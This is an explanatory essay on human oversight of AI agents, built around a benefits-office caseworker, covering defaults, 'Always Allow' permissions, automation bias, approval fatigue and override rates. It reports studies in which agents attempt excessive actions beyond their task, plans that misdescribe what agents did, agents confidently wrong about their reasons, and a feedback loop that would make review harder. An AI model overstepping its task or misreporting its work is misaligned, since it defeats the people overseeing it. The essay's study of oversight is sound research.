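A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no meaningful difference, though it was only 75 pence. Attitudes mattered more, since participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The task was also short and had low stakes, and Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's recommendation required extra documentation.

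An office could also equalise the work by requiring reasons for both answers. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students had to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's suggestions for their writing. When they accepted flawed suggestions, their most common justification was a vague endorsement, and some repeated the AI's rationale. Some students rejected every flawed suggestion with the words "Not really necessary", but most who rejected a suggestion that rested on an invalid inference correctly identified the flaw. A compulsory text box therefore can't give reviewers good reasons, though it can record those they have. The caseworker would find it harder to give a stock answer to a specific question such as "What links this earnings record to this person?"

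### Standing permissions

People grant a standing permission to avoid answering each request, so it is weak evidence of what they want. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a study of 16 users of AI agents. Thirteen said that they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss approval requests, and only three read the requests carefully. The sample is tiny, but the behaviour makes sense, because the button stops interruptions in the middle of a task.

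Approvals given one at a time aren't much better evidence of a lasting preference. Salerno and colleagues argue that people may approve repeatedly out of fatigue or pressure to deliver, and that a system shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a wish to automate the decision. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing the same kinds of request again and again. In their survey, 20.6% of respondents said they approved requests by default, while 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time. An approval log alone wouldn't reliably distinguish these two groups, because someone who insists on being asked may still say yes nearly every time.

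Even a careful approval may not apply to the next case. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which 203 people in the US set permissions for an imagined personal assistant. The same person would often share a type of data, such as location, with one app or for one purpose but not another. Similarly, a caseworker may approve a suspension over an income mismatch because she knows the employer's records are reliable. If the software applies her approval to all income mismatches, it may include cases where that reason doesn't hold.

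One response is to narrow the permissions. *Options, Not Clicks* presents ConLeash, a system that limits each "Always Allow" to a particular kind of action on particular resources. The 16 participants chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of cases with ConLeash, about 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary version, which allowed unrestricted use of the tool, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. More standing permissions aren't a benefit in themselves, but each of these covered less. The caseworker might accept a rule for mismatches under £20 a month where the employer has confirmed the record, but reject one for all mismatches.

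The evidence for letting people write their rules in advance, before any request interrupts them, is discouraging, though the idea seems sensible. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. The task required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For another, an AI model approved some actions and passed the rest, including all 7 excessive ones, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

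| | Participant decides every action | AI model screens first | Participant's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with its own rules blocked the fewest excessive actions. After adjustment, its blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on everything. This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the group with AI screening did not. Participants nevertheless rated their control about equally high under all three arrangements.

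Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they postponed most decisions instead of making them in advance. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead, participants approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It is unclear why these participants approved so much more when asked. Those who had chosen "never" for a category received no requests about it, so more permissive people may have answered a larger share of the requests. That can't explain the whole result, because the group let more excessive actions through even when the automatic blocks are counted as refusals. Perhaps people who have written a rule assume that it has already dealt with the dangerous cases, but Yan didn't test this. Yan also recruited some of this group separately after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start.

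These studies suggest that people's choices depend on when they make them. People who want to get rid of a request press "Always Allow", while people who set rules in advance mostly avoid committing themselves. The participants and tasks differed too much to be sure that timing explains the difference, but either way, a standing permission is poor evidence of what someone thinks about a case they have never seen.

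### When a default helps

If a system is right more often than its reviewers, a default in its favour can improve decisions. Suppose the agent would be right in 900 of 1,000 files and the caseworker, working alone, in 800. They disagree about 220 files, and the agent is right in 160 of these. The caseworker would make 200 mistakes if she always followed her own judgement and 100 if she always kept the agent's answer. She would make 40 if she could recognise the 60 files in which she was right and the agent was wrong, and overrode the agent only in those.

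The agent's better average performance is therefore a good reason to make its answer the default, but not to make that default hard to override. Whether an override helps depends on who is right when the two disagree, and how well the caseworker can tell. Requiring a little extra effort to override might help an overconfident reviewer. If she is right only half the time when she feels 70% sure, effort that deters her from overriding when she is less than 70% sure would prevent overrides that do more harm than good. But the same effort would worsen the decisions of a colleague who has a realistic view of her own judgement, so feedback on past overrides would be a better remedy.

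Experience can also weaken a default's influence, even when the default is good. In one of Roth and colleagues' experiments, 165 people chose between two options 100 times, with one option already selected. The better option changed sides at random, so without the default they could only have guessed. About 90% kept the default at first. Where the default always paid more, participants kept it in 89% of rounds overall, so they did much better than by guessing.

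For other participants, the default protected against a rare loss. Rejecting it earned one point more in 90% of rounds and ten points less in the other 10%, so keeping it was slightly better on average. Only 38% kept it by the third round, and 33% kept it overall. Roth and colleagues attribute this to people relying on a few past experiences. A loss that occurs in one round out of ten appears in only 41% of five-round samples.

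If the office pre-selected "Request payslip" as a precaution, its caseworkers would notice a delay in almost every file but rarely notice a prevented eviction. They might soon start to undo the default. A pre-selected "Approve" saves time every day and rarely fails, so they might leave it in place. Participants in Roth and colleagues' study saw the result of both options after every round. A caseworker who never hears what happened to a household has even less chance to learn that "Approve" was the wrong default.

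### What to tell the reviewer

A reviewer needs to know that somebody or something has already chosen, who or what it was, when, how far the choice extends and how to undo it. For two of the forms, the information might look like this:

| | Ticked "Approve" | Standing permission |
|---|---|---|
| What has happened | "Approve" was already marked when you opened this file | The agent suspended this payment without asking you |
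| Who or what chose | The software marks "Approve" on every file | You did |
| When | Before the agent had examined this household | On 3 March, while you were reviewing another household |
| How far it extends | This file only | All income mismatches under £200 a month, until 30 June |
| How to undo it | Select another answer; you need not give reasons | Cancel it in your settings; restore this payment separately |

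As with a removed option, knowing where a pre-selected choice came from helps her judge how much weight to give it. If the software marks "Approve" on every file, the mark contains no information about this household. If a program marked it after comparing records, she would want to know how often the program is right in similar files. The time of the selection also matters, because a recommendation made on Monday can't take account of a payslip that arrived on Tuesday.

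People easily misjudge how far a permission extends. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asked an agent to change one project but gave it access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too. Another wanted a permanent place to see which permissions were active. Most of the commercial agents Michael and Roesner examined gave users prominent controls over permissions they had granted earlier, but few of the systems in the research literature let users edit or revoke one. Revoking a permission does not undo actions already taken under it, but the caseworker could easily assume that cancelling her rule had restored the payments it stopped.

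A default can influence people even when they are told it is one. In another of Roth and colleagues' experiments, more than 70% of participants at first chose a button openly marked as the "recommended default for most users". This was sensible, since they had little else to go on. When a mistake could make a household lose its home, the office could leave every answer unmarked and ask the caseworker for her own view before showing her the agent's. This takes longer, so it suits the few files with serious consequences better than the whole queue.

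When silence counts as approval, the reviewer has to learn the rule and the deadline beforehand, because she can't read a notice inside a request she hasn't opened. The office also has to know when she is away. If she is ill on Friday and a household's payment is due to stop at five o'clock that day, the office can protect the household only by passing the file to a colleague or by letting the payment continue until someone has reviewed the case.

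## Automation bias and tired reviewers

A caseworker can have every option available, with none preselected, and still approve a suspension that she had the evidence to refuse. Suppose her screen shows "Recommended: suspend" and, a few lines down, different dates of birth for the two records the agent matched. She reads the recommendation, presses "Approve" and opens the next file.

### Errors of commission and omission

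Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead to an error of commission, in which a person follows a wrong suggestion, as the caseworker did despite the dates of birth. It can also lead to an error of omission, in which the person misses something because the system didn't flag it. Suppose the file contains a letter about a new baby, which entitles the household to a higher payment. The agent compares only incomes, so it doesn't flag the letter, and the caseworker never reads it.

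A wrong decision doesn't prove that she was biased. If the employer had sent a false record that would have fooled anybody, she could have weighed the evidence properly and still suspended an honest household. She may also approve a correct suspension without reading the file, and then her bias does no harm in that case. The test of bias is what she would have done with the same file and no suggestion. Nobody can run that test on a single decision, so experiments compare groups of people who work with and without the system.

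Errors of omission are harder for an office to find, because the log has no entry for a question that nobody raised, but they can be common. In the text-labelling study described earlier, experts who received software suggestions found fewer of the passages the software had missed than experts who worked without suggestions.

### Four things that resemble automation bias

| | What the caseworker does | How it differs from automation bias |
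|---|---|---|
| Justified reliance | She accepts a date that the agent copied from a form, because a check of 1,000 such dates found two errors | She has good grounds for trusting the date, even if this one is wrong |
| Approval fatigue | She reads the day's first requests carefully and hardly looks at the sixtieth | The number of requests causes the lapse, and sixty requests from a colleague could do the same |
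| Complacency | After months without trouble, she stops opening the log in which the agent lists its failed checks | She has stopped watching the system, but she isn't following a suggestion |
| Anchoring | The agent estimates hidden earnings of £900 a month. She works through the payslips and arrives at £750, while a colleague who never saw the estimate arrives at £500 | She weighs the evidence herself, but starts from the agent's number |

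Fatigue, complacency and automation bias often occur together. A tired caseworker is probably more likely to follow a wrong recommendation, and complacency makes errors of omission more likely. But these problems call for different remedies, so it helps to know which one is at work. A notice about trusting computers too much won't help a caseworker with sixty requests to answer before five o'clock. Hiding the agent's estimate until she has made her own would prevent anchoring but wouldn't get her to open the log.

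Justified reliance is the hardest to tell apart from automation bias, since nobody can check everything. Whether she should rely on the agent depends on how often it is right in similar cases, how much harm a mistake would do and how easily she could check. Comparing two dates of birth takes a few seconds, and a wrongful suspension can leave a household unable to pay its rent, so skipping the comparison would be hard to justify even if the agent were right 95% of the time.

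### Reasons that make a recommendation more persuasive

An obvious remedy is to have the agent explain itself. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators, who made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 entries to an innovation challenge. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

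Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation were 19% more likely to agree with it, especially when it was to reject. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research from August 2026, puts agreement at 54% without AI and roughly 75% with either kind of recommendation, so the 19% probably means percentage points. The evaluators without AI never saw its recommendations, so the 54% is how often people and the AI would have agreed anyway. Seeing the recommendation seems to have changed about one decision in five.

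Agreeing with the AI more often isn't a fault in itself. According to the 2025 paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but giving the AI's reasons was no better than giving its recommendation alone. In Okoone's account, recommendations alone brought evaluators closer to the judgement of four experts, and adding reasons removed that gain.

The overall agreement rates were similar, but the kinds of mistake differed. When the AI gave reasons for rejecting an entry, evaluators advanced fewer entries that the experts would have rejected, but rejected "substantially" more that the experts would have advanced. Okoone gives no error rates, so the size of this effect is less clear than its direction.

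*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) draws on the same experiment and describes how the reasons had this effect. Evaluators who received them engaged less with the entries themselves and were less likely to override the AI, even when overriding it would have improved the decision. Lane and colleagues found that people were swayed by how persuasive the text was and how consistent it was across the judging criteria, qualities that a wrong recommendation can also have.

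Asking people to engage more closely might not fix this, because they can spend more time thinking about a recommendation without spending more time on the evidence. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2024), evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's rejections on subjective criteria agreed with it more, particularly when it gave no reasons.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to the benefits office. Its "wrong" decisions were those that four experts disagreed with, since nobody yet knew which innovations would succeed. Judging an early idea is also more a matter of taste than deciding whether two records belong to one person. Still, the caseworker's agent could easily produce the same kind of text. "Three consecutive months of undeclared earnings, consistent with regular part-time work" reads like a colleague's considered view. It gives her a reason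 to approve but doesn't mention the dates of birth.

The approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested gave facts but no recommendation, and it reduced approvals of unsafe actions. No experiment has directly compared giving reviewers facts with giving them reasons, but it makes sense that a reviewer would learn more from "the dates of birth differ" than from an argument for suspension. Okoone reports that the researchers suggest testing a display that gives reasons on both sides.

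### Recruiters with a good tool and a mediocre one

If people follow a system because it is usually right, a better system might make them less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models this. A recruiter gains 1 from a correct decision about a candidate. She can rely on a tool's output, or she can guarantee a correct decision by checking, but the effort of checking reduces her gain by *C*. She checks only when she thinks the probability that the candidate is good is between *C* and 1 − *C*.

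Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of checking takes away 0.2, leaving 0.8. If the tool makes her 75% sure of the answer, following it without checking is worth 0.75, so she checks and gets the decision right. If a better tool makes her 85% sure, following it is worth 0.85, so she doesn't check and is wrong 15% of the time. The better tool leads to worse decisions, and only a perfect one would make her checking unnecessary.

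The recruiter isn't being foolish, since she ends up with 0.85 instead of 0.8. The loss falls on people who depend on the decision but don't do the checking, such as the households in the benefits office example.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications by the candidate's mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned tool, learning after each one whether they were right. They then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The main results come from those 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

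Adding the estimated effects to the average for recruiters without a tool gives these results:

| Tool | Recruiters' accuracy | Recommendations followed | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | – | 20.2 s |
| Right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 53.1% | 30.2 s |
| Right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 73.9% | 18.8 s |
| Always right | 84.8% | 84.9% | 18.8 s |

The difference in time is large and statistically significant. The difference in accuracy between the two imperfect tools is one percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's claim that the better tool led to worse decisions relies on another measure, which combines each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it on a scale from 1 to 10. On that scale, recruiters with the weaker tool did about 0.2 points better, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

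Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the 85% tool working alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten points. He would therefore sooner remove people from simple prediction tasks than try to keep them attentive. He also doubts that the study's accuracy result would replicate, because the difference between the tools was small and the p-value was only just below the usual threshold. He is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with the good tool did slightly better than those with no AI, contrary to a popular account that Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*.

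The best measure of automation bias would be how often recruiters followed wrong recommendations. Dell’Acqua doesn't report it, but the table allows an estimate. A recruiter is right if she follows a correct recommendation or rejects a wrong one, so

share of wrong recommendations followed = (following rate − recruiter's accuracy + tool's error rate) ÷ (2 × tool's error rate).

For the 85% tool this is (0.739 − 0.744 + 0.15) ÷ 0.30, or about 48%, and for the 75% tool it is about 5%. The 5% figure is hard to believe, because people got 28% of applications wrong without help. The study may have counted "following" as something other than simple agreement. The estimate is consistent with people relying too much on the better tool, but it is too unreliable to prove that they did.

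Collins's proposal to remove the reviewer is strong where a tool is known to be better than the people who check it. The benefits office may not know how accurate its agent is, and its caseworkers sometimes have information about a household that the agent doesn't have. But if an office found that reviewers made its agent's decisions worse and kept them only for appearances, it would have no good argument against his proposal.

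### Telling reviewers the error rate

The study doesn't establish whether stating an error rate changes how carefully people work, even though the recruiters read how accurate their tool was before they began. Those with the 85% tool also had a better tool, and the two descriptions were worded differently. One said that the tool had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other said "well" and "some mistakes". Collins points out that any of these differences could explain the results, and he suspects that the numbers had no effect. Giving the same tool different stated error rates would separate the effect of the number from the effect of the tool's quality.

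People also sometimes override a system when it is right. Recruiters with the perfect tool read that its recommendations were correct in more than 99% of instances, but they still departed from about 15% of them and were wrong each time. In an interview published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes fact-checkers who saw an AI's confidence in each statement. When the AI was very confident, they did worse than it would have done alone, and they sometimes overrode it even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

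In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who underestimates her tool makes better decisions because she checks more often. Understating an agent's accuracy to its reviewers would still be a mistake as well as a deception. The model assumes that checking always reveals the right answer, but real reviewers who distrust a tool also override good recommendations.

An overall error rate also doesn't show which files are likely to be wrong. If the caseworker learns that the agent is wrong in 5% of files, she still doesn't know where to look. It would help her more to learn that it is wrong in 1% of files where the national insurance numbers match and 20% of files where it matched by name alone, because she could then spend her time on the second group. These rates have to come from checked cases. The agent's confidence scores are a poor substitute unless somebody has compared them with its record. One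 developer who uses coding agents told researchers that a coding agent is wrong about its reasons 10% of the time and still sounds very confident.

### Warning reviewers and asking for their view first

An office can easily add a warning about automation bias to its training or to every screen, but a reviewer who reads it still won't know what to be suspicious of. In Dell'Acqua's study, all the recruiters with imperfect tools read that their tool had made mistakes on close calls, yet those with the 85% accurate tool spent slightly less time than recruiters with no tool. Since no group used the same tool without the warning, the study can't show whether it helped. It does show that people can still rely heavily on a tool after a general warning.

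There is a better reason to ask the caseworker to record her own view before she sees the agent's. She can't anchor on an estimate she hasn't seen, and she has to look through the file, so she has some chance of finding the letter about the baby. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this and note that it also leaves a record for later audits. It is a cognitive forcing function, a design that requires or encourages people to think analytically when they decide. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that such designs can reduce over-reliance on AI, though that supports the general approach more than this version of it.

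Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users may like these designs less. The caseworker would have to do the whole job before getting any help, which removes much of the reason for having an agent. The idea hardly makes sense for a coding agent that asks permission to run a command, because the user has no view about a command she hasn't seen. But she could say beforehand which files she expects the agent to change, and compare that with the request.

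### Developers who oversee agents

The experiments so far put people in front of one recommendation at a time. People who work with agents face long series of actions, and Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers about how they keep up. They held the interviews in July and August 2025, and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Few participants watched an agent while it worked. Most put their effort into planning with it beforehand and reviewing the result, and they had found four shortcuts for the review:

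- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

Some of this reliance may be justified. Tests are a real check if somebody has made sure that they cover what the software must do, and one participant argued that people could then ignore the code and take responsibility for the tests. Tests that the agent wrote and nobody read are weaker evidence. Relying on the plan is riskier, because it describes only what the agent intended to do. A caseworker who reads "I will compare names, dates of birth and addresses" may assume that all three matched.

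The developers often knew that they were trusting an agent on unfamiliar work, even though this behavior looks most like automation bias. One said of code that used an unfamiliar library, "I usually will have to trust the model." A warning would have given this developer no new information. The developer needed knowledge of the library, or a colleague who had it. Another developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and two agents built on similar models may not.

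The developers also reviewed code more carefully when more was at stake. One read and approved every line meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. The interviews didn't measure how many errors got through, so they can't show which shortcuts are safe.

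Participants said that when an agent corrects a mistake, it may also change things elsewhere, so the developer has to review everything again. A fairly simple remedy is for ordinary software to list what has changed since her last review. The same kind of list would help the caseworker when the agent resubmits a suspension after a payslip has arrived.

### What approval rates can't show

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is catching unsafe requests. According to Anthropic, users approve more than 90% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and people cite numbers like this as evidence of approval fatigue. But suppose a user answers 1,000 requests, of which 20 are unsafe, and approves 970, or 97%. She may have refused all 20 unsafe requests and 10 harmless ones, or she may have refused 30 harmless requests and approved everything unsafe.

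To check whether its reviewers are paying attention, an office needs requests to which it already knows the answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and recording whether the reviewer catches them. If a caseworker approves 12 of 50 faulty suspensions for invented households, she has missed 24%, which is a much better measure of her attention than her approval rate. The office could then give her a break or more training. Mitchell and colleagues also propose tracking whether review times fall while approvals stay the same, or whether people stop asking for information when the stakes rise. They warn that all this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it to judge performance. A caseworker who knows that her manager times her reviews may also just leave each file open for longer.

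### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets and the less she knows about what is happening. She is then least prepared when her help is most needed, which is when the system fails.

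In the benefits office, a caseworker who spent years comparing records may know that one local employer always files late. After two years of answering the agent's requests, she may have stopped looking for such patterns, and a new colleague may never learn to. Neither of them sees the easy mismatches any more, so they mainly handle the files that require the most skill.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train or evaluate their agents. Tired reviewers tend to approve text that is fluent and easy to skim, so training on their approvals could produce agents that write more of it, making careful review even harder. Developers could cause this unintentionally just by treating each approval as a sign that the action was good.

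Some parts of this argument have stronger evidence than others. The claim that people lose skills they don't use is plausible and is based on a long history of automation research. Some of the newer evidence is less direct, such as early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Other newer evidence comes from users' own accounts of boredom. Nobody has yet shown the predicted feedback loop in a deployed agent.

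Some findings don't fit a simple loss of vigilance. Anthropic's experienced users interrupted their agents more often than new users did. Dell'Acqua's recruiters were about as accurate on their last 16 applications as on the 16 before, though an hour's work is weak evidence of what would happen over two years. Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise actions within a plan that is already running. That distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting to agents will be harder.

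Oversight also poses an economic problem, even if reviewers lose no skill. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. If the caseworker needs five minutes to read a file properly and the agent is wrong in one file out of 20, she finds an error every 100 minutes on average. If the agent improves to one error in 200 files, she finds one every 17 hours or so. Each household still has as much to lose, but her manager will find it harder to justify the time.

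Many of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose therefore change the job itself. They recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without the agent, and no productivity targets that discourage careful reading. They accept that better explanations and records are necessary but argue that no interface alone can eliminate the fatigue of a long session.

### Which information helps

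| What the reviewer gets | Likely effect on wrongful approvals | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the action, set against the instruction it must satisfy | Fewer | An experiment with 80 volunteers |
| Written reasons for the recommendation | No improvement, and more wrongful rejections of good entries | An experiment with 228 evaluators |
| Ticks that rest on the agent's own account | Little change, but more confidence, even in wrong answers | A study of 12 people |
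| The system's overall error rate | Unclear | The recruiter study, which varied several things at once |
| Error rates for different kinds of case | Probably fewer, if she has time to read the doubtful ones | Argument |
| A general warning about automation bias | Probably little change alone | Argument and interviews |
| The evidence first and the recommendation after her own answer | Probably fewer, at a cost in time | Research on related designs |

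This is a reason for the benefits office to put "the dates of birth differ" at the top of the screen and the agent's argument for suspension further down, or behind a button that works only after the caseworker has answered. It is also a reason to count the requests before rewriting them. A caseworker with six hours for reviewing can spend nine minutes on each of 40 files, but only 90 seconds on each of 240. If a file takes five minutes to read, she will have to guess at most of the 240, however well the screen is written. The office would have to send her fewer files, for example by letting software settle the mismatches that an exact rule can decide.

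## Decisions that do not bind

With a shorter queue, the caseworker has time to notice that the two dates of birth differ, and she refuses the suspension. On Thursday afternoon a team leader reverses her refusal, which she didn't know he could do, and the household's payment still stops on Friday.

A binding decision settles what happens. People use "non-binding" in two ways. An AI system's recommendation is non-binding if the reviewer can reject it, and the reviewer's own decision is non-binding if the system or someone else in the organisation can ignore or reverse it. The caseworker was free to reject the agent's recommendation, and she did, but her refusal didn't bind the office. If the office tells her that "the AI only advises", she still doesn't know whether her own decision is binding.

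### When an optional recommendation decides the case

A recommendation that a reviewer may reject can still determine the outcome of most cases. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks and other partners. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its partners made the actual decisions.

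Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The CJEU held that SCHUFA's credit score itself met all of these conditions. The word "decision" was broad enough to include a calculated probability, and SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The score therefore counts as a decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it.

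The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ couldn't demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA wouldn't have made a decision. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because banks generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Under the ruling, such a score is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents, and only if further safeguards also apply.

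The Court didn't say how much reliance is too much. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. That description doesn't rule out that banks would have refused many of the same applicants anyway because their incomes were too low. The case also concerned a score that one company passes to another, so it is less clear how far the Court's reasoning extends to an office that runs its own agent. But even there, calling the agent's output a recommendation doesn't establish that the caseworker makes the decision.

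The office could measure how much the agent's recommendation affects decisions by hiding it in a random sample of files. Suppose the agent recommends suspending payments in 200 similar files. Caseworkers suspend 90 of the 100 payments where they can see the recommendation, and 60 of the 100 where they can't. Seeing the recommendation then changes the result in about 30 files out of 100. In most of the others, caseworkers would have suspended the payment anyway.

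Some of those 30 changes may be improvements, so the office would also have to check which decisions were right. People do follow bad advice in such settings. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had participants judge defendants with support from a supposed AI system and found that incorrect support affected their judgements.

### Override rates in Poland

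Most offices don't run such a test. They may know only how often reviewers override the system, and that number is hard to interpret.

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups with different access to training and other support. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) describes it as a tool for advising caseworkers, who could change the result. About a third of unemployed people were put in the group that the rules excluded from most programmes, and they had no right of appeal. Staff changed only 0.58% of the results (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*).

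The staff may have simply deferred to the computer, and they had reasons to. Anyone who changed a result had to write a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered every change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. That December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that staff feared repercussions from their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Not knowing that they could change a result can't be the whole explanation, since 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once.

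But counsellors could also influence the result before the computer calculated it. They asked open questions and then ticked answers from a fixed list, which the unemployed person didn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if she thought the main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest group whatever the automatic score. A later paper, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that they also worked around it without openly correcting it. A counsellor who picks an answer to get the result she wants is recorded as agreeing with the computer.

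A low override rate doesn't show that the algorithm was accurate either, only that overrides can't have corrected many errors. If an independent check had found 10% of the results wrong, overriding 0.58% of all results could have corrected at most about one error in 17. If the check had found only 0.5% wrong, the same number of overrides could have corrected every error.

Some overrides may also have introduced errors. Under the training materials, staff could change a result if they sensed a mismatch between a person's attitude and her answers, so a suspicious counsellor could overrule a correct result. A later government withdrew the tool after Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. The ruling concerned data protection and rested on procedural grounds, so it doesn't settle how accurate the tool was.

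### People who could adjust a recommendation

A high override rate would not have been reassuring by itself. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) report an experiment in which people changed most of the recommendations they received and made them slightly worse on average.

The 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, predicted how US high school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's socio-economic status and the student's favourite subject. Each participant made 20 predictions. Before each set of five, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and the researchers had selected the human estimates to be almost identical to the model's. For 108 participants, the estimate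 automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

Participants who couldn't adjust the estimate chose the model over another person 66% of the time. Those who could adjust it chose the model 7 percentage points more often, which Sele and Chugunova report as an increase in "uptake". The experiment didn't offer the option of working without a recommendation.

The average error was 17.4 percentiles without adjustments and 18.0 with them. This difference is small but statistically significant. Participants did not simply accept what they saw, since they adjusted 63% of the estimates even though the software had already filled them in. Their problem was knowing which ones to adjust:

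| | Estimates with smaller errors | Estimates wrong by at least 26 percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Share that participants adjusted | 64% | 60% |
| Average adjustment when they made one | 11.3 percentiles | 9.6 percentiles |

If a human check is meant to catch the worst mistakes, these participants failed. One likely reason is that they had only the information the model had. A student whose score differs greatly from the prediction is probably unusual in some way the nine facts don't reveal, so a person looking at the same facts can't foresee the mistake. The participants also never learned whether their adjustments had helped. Sele and Chugunova accept that expertise and information could change the result.

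Allowing adjustments could still be worthwhile if it persuades more people to use a much more accurate source. Suppose the alternative to the model has an average error of 25 percentiles and people choose the model at the same rates as in the experiment. If they can't adjust its estimates, the overall average error is 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34 × 25, or about 20.0. If they can, it is 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27 × 25, or about 19.9, so greater use of the model roughly offsets the error that adjustments add. When the alternative is as accurate as the model, as it was in the experiment, adjustments only add error. The benefits office may not face this trade-off, because it can require its caseworkers to use the agent.

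### Refusals that other people can reverse

The participants' adjustments took effect, but a reviewer's decision may not. The simplest example is an advisory vote. Suppose three caseworkers vote on each suspension and the majority decides. The third vote matters only if the other two caseworkers disagree. If those two each approve 90% of files, independently of each other, the third vote decides the outcome in only 18% of files (2 × 0.9 × 0.1).

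If the panel only advises a manager, its votes don't directly decide anything, but the caseworkers can still persuade the manager. Knowing this should lead them to explain their votes, because a bare "Refuse" gives the manager little to consider, and a reason such as "The dates of birth differ" might change the manager's mind. A caseworker who thinks her vote is final has no reason to write the explanation.

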